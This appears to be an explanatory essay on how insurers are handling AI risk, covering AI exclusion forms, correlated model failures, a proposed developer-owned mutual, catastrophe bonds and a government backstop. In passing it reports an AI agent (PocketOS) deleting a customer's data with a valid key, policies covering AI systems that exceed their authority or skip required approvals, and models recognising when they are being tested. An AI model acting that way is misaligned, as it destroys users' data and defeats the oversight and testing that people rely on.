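Most business insurance policies were written before AI agents existed and don't mention AI, either to cover losses from it or to exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quotes an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent. Insurers may therefore already owe money for AI losses that they never priced.

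Many insurers have begun to close this gap with exclusions. In July 2025 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for American insurers, published a set of optional exclusion forms that insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three versions.

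| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a firm's products and completed work |

The broadest form excludes any claim that arises out of generative AI. If a builder used a model only for one cost estimate, the insurer could refuse a later claim to which that estimate contributed.

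The most quoted measure of how far the exclusions have spread comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. According to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, it found 4,078 records of generative-AI exclusions in filings with state regulators up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369, across 49 states, were already in force. Because the records are of filings rather than policies, an insurer that files the same wording in 40 states could account for 40 of them. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show that any customer's policy contains it. The count therefore doesn't support the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The article names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the companies that had filed by April, but AI Central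 reports that AIG told a state regulator it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited.

Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from Berkley that bars claims arising from anyone's "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", so a company could lose cover because its supplier used AI. Wording this broad may also backfire on the insurer, since courts read ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour.

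Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes such exclusions. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh told leading insurers that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so one would expect it to object.

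Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly confirmed that they cover attacks involving AI. But cyber policies are generally written for losses caused by an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that the PocketOS agent deleted the data with a valid key, so a typical policy might not have paid. Cover for AI claims can also be limited, so a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 for them.

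A few policies now cover agents' mistakes directly. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell one to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. The National Law Review reports that it will cover losses when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. The PocketOS accident fits this description fairly well. The policy will also cover payments sent to the wrong place and unexpectedly large bills for AI use.

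Buyers of AI policies still have to read the definitions. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, so a customer that switched to its developer's newest model could lose coverage without noticing. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, a description that could fit any frontier model.

The insurance available to developers is tiny relative to their size. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, less than Anthropic earned in seven hours during the third quarter of 2026. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Setting money aside this way makes claims easier to pay, but the developer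 still bears the whole loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no one offers that much.

Anthropic similarly warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It said it might also be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in the National Law Review). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic also warned that its "contractual protections" might be insufficient. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe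 is. But what Anthropic said about the shortage of insurance matches what insurers and brokers report.

### Why insurers leave out the underlying model

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in one widely used model. If 10,000 customers each lost $5 million, the total would be $50 billion. That is more than three times the size of the worldwide cyber insurance market in 2025, which was worth nearly $15 billion according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

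Adding customers does not dilute the risk of shared failures, as the earlier calculation showed. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for Aon or the insurers QBE and Generali, therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at model suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers.

Excluding model failures makes the remaining cover affordable, but it leaves uninsured the risk that customers can do least about. Suppose a customer pays a developer $400,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty update. Under the usual liability cap, the developer would owe at most $400,000. If the customer's insurer excluded model failures, the customer would bear at least $4.6 million of the loss.

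The exclusion could also be hard to apply. When an agent sends a refund to the wrong person, the model has failed in some sense. If the insurer could treat every such mistake as a fault in the underlying model, the policy would cover almost nothing. An exclusion limited to a defect that harms, say, at least 100 businesses within a week would be clearer, but a customer might wait months to learn whether enough others had suffered the same failure.

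### A mutual insurer owned by developers

Trout proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would buy this cover from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mandate would leave routine errors to the ordinary market. It would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still be bearing its own losses.

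If one insurer covered every frontier developer, it could afford to study the dangers of their models because no competitor could use its research to undercut it. Developers also couldn't escape its safety rules by switching to a more lenient insurer. If the insurer were a mutual, its profits would belong to the developers it covered, so it would have less reason to overcharge than an ordinary monopoly. And since each developer's money would help pay for the others' accidents, each would have reason to insist on careful inspections.

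A mutual would struggle because it would have so few members. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that costs the mutual $100 billion. Its expected claims would be $500 million a year, and if premiums only matched that sum, collecting enough for one accident would take 200 years. Members would have to provide most of the money at the start or promise to pay after a disaster, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the bill.

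Developers that jointly owned their insurer would elect the people who set their safety rules, and could vote for lenient rules or for ones that a new competitor couldn't afford to meet. They would also have to reveal weaknesses in their models to an organisation that their rivals co-own. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form without government intervention, and considers the objections that nobody can price the risk, that insurers would become a powerful lobby, and that the scheme might displace direct regulation.

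### Do insurers make companies safer?

The case for the mutual depends partly on whether its inspections would prevent accidents, as supporters expect. Insurance reduces accidents only if the insurer's prevention efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. For example, insurance might make a developer less careful and raise its chance of a large loss from 2% to 2.5%. If the insurer's inspections then cut the chance by 1 percentage point, it would fall to 1.5%, lower than without insurance. A cut of only 0.2 points would leave it at 2.3%, which is still above the original 2%.

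Trout argues that the first outcome is most likely for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers will leave a developer whose model deletes their files, so developers already have a commercial reason to prevent that mistake. Customers have less reason to leave over a danger to outsiders, and a developer racing its rivals may neglect it. An insurer with a lot of money at stake could correct this if it understands the technology, covers few enough companies to inspect each one closely and does not have to compete by relaxing its standards.

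*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products for fire hazards. In 1959 insurers also founded an institute for highway safety, which later rated cars on how well they protected people in crashes. The article credits the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. Better roads, seat belts and traffic laws also contributed, and the institute did not exist for most of that period. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* similarly argues that companies today would adopt better safeguards to get lower premiums.

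*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, draws a much less hopeful lesson from experience with cybersecurity. Cyber insurers stood to save money by making their customers harder to hack, but they had trouble finding out which safeguards worked. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often took charge after a breach and discouraged written reports, because a court might later order their client to hand them over. This also kept insurers from learning from the breach. Schwarcz and another legal scholar, Kenneth Abraham, have described further failures, which Trout acknowledges. Some insurers charged too little to win customers, and others encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

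The two sides partly agree. Trout also expects little from an ordinary competitive market, which is what cyber insurance was, and would replace it with a single mutual insurer under a legal mandate. But this proposal relies mainly on the nuclear precedent, which is imperfect, and reactors also have a strict government regulator. The problem with lawyers would remain too, because a developer facing a huge lawsuit would have the same reason not to write down what went wrong. The mandate would have to give the insurer access to test results and accident records, and ideally prevent what it learned from being used in court.

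Many supporters of insurance have a financial interest in it. Dattani, Kvist and Trout work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to a note to Trout's summary of the mandate proposal, the research was complete before Trout joined the company, and the company did not pay for it.

### Making rivals pay what is left

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers should have to pay. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American insurers already work under a similar rule, since state guaranty associations make surviving insurers cover many of the claims against an insurer that fails.

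Suppose a developer causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay $240 billion. Four rivals, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, would split the remaining $760 billion, owing $304 billion, $228 billion, $152 billion and $76 billion. If the yearly chance of that accident was 1 in 1,000, the rival with the 20% share would have an expected cost of $152 million a year from another company's model. Giving away a safety tool that halved the risk would save that rival $76 million a year, so it would gain even if the tool cost it $50 million a year. Friedman expects companies to share research, audit one another and perhaps form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done. The law might need to exempt their agreements from competition rules.

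The proposal could make each developer less careful, since others would help pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should owe nothing until the developer at fault has run out of money. That seems sufficient for ordinary moral hazard, because a developer would have to go bankrupt to benefit. But Friedman also worries about losing a company that is close to an important safety discovery, and suggests that rivals could pay earlier, as a loan.

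The formula for the shares is a weaker point because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size, so a careful company would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. A good formula would have to include safety test results, which brings back the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

The rivals might also be unable to pay. A developer with Anthropic's $239 billion in cash could not immediately pay the $304 billion share, and the same disaster would probably depress every AI company's share price when it needed to raise money. Capping each company's payment, as is done for nuclear operators, would avoid a chain of bankruptcies but leave victims with less. As Friedman concedes, the scheme also does nothing if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

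### Catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among the ways to pay for losses too large for insurers. Investors buy the bonds, and a separate company holds their money in safe assets. If a defined disaster occurs before the bonds mature, the money goes to the insurer that arranged them. Otherwise the investors get their money back, with interest that includes payment for the risk.

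Suppose the developers' mutual sold $1 billion of bonds with a 1% yearly chance of a payout, and investors wanted 6% a year above the interest on the safe assets. The mutual would pay $60 million a year for protection with an expected payout of $10 million a year. That is expensive, but the $1 billion would already be set aside when a disaster happened, so the payout would not depend on a developer's or insurer's ability to pay.

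A catastrophe bond must define the disaster precisely. The payout on a hurricane bond can depend on wind speed or air pressure, which weather stations measure within hours, but investigators might need years to establish that an AI model helped cause an epidemic. The payout could instead depend on total insured losses from a named kind of event, such as an AI agent shutting down several power grids, but then the bond would not cover kinds of disaster its drafters hadn't imagined. Insurers have sold a few such bonds for cyberattacks since 2023, and these are probably the closest precedent.

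Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes do not depend on the stock market. An AI disaster could bring down the shares of AI companies, which many of the same investors own, so they would presumably demand more interest on bonds that covered one. The market is also small, with well under $100 billion of catastrophe bonds outstanding worldwide in 2025, compared with the $760 billion that the developer in the earlier example could not pay.

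### A government backstop

Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* recounts that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, after which many of them stopped covering terrorism and governments stepped in. The American programme, which began in 2002, requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. After an officially certified attack, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80% of the rest and can recover some of this later through a charge on policyholders. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

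Under the same rules for AI, an insurer with $10 billion of relevant premiums and $7 billion of claims would pay the first $2 billion. The government would pay $4 billion of the remaining $5 billion, and the insurer would pay the other $1 billion. Knowing that it could lose only $3 billion, the insurer might be willing to cover failures of the underlying model. The duty to offer cover would be essential, because a backstop for insurers would not help customers whose policies exclude AI.

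Some industry officials have called for an American backstop, according to the Hindustan Times article. Trout and colleagues think governments should prepare before a disaster. In their scenario, an AI accident causes about $100 billion of direct damage, insurers suddenly withdraw cover, businesses stop using AI, and the economy loses several trillion dollars. They do not present this as a forecast, and the larger loss depends on insurers and businesses all pulling back at once. A backstop already in place would make such a pullback less likely.

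Like any insurance, a backstop can encourage carelessness. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the effect of expecting a government rescue. If the government promised to pay the $760 billion in the earlier example, and the accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the promise would be worth $760 million a year to the people it protected. Providing it for free would subsidize dangerous models. A fee that fell when a developer improved its safety would be better, but regulators would have to set it without knowing whether the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

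Unlike the nuclear scheme, a backstop for AI need not limit what developers owe. Congress could have the government pay victims and then recover the money from the developer at fault. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the industry oppose a liability shield because the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks. Recovering the money would preserve some of that incentive, but only up to the value of the developer's assets.

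Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume money can repair the harm afterwards, which is not true of an existential catastrophe. The opinion piece also calls for financial backstops, but only alongside licences, independent tests and legal power to stop a dangerous model before release. The objection is right about human extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate. But after a long failure of the power grid, money could rebuild substations and keep businesses solvent, so arranging it in advance would matter a great deal to the survivors.
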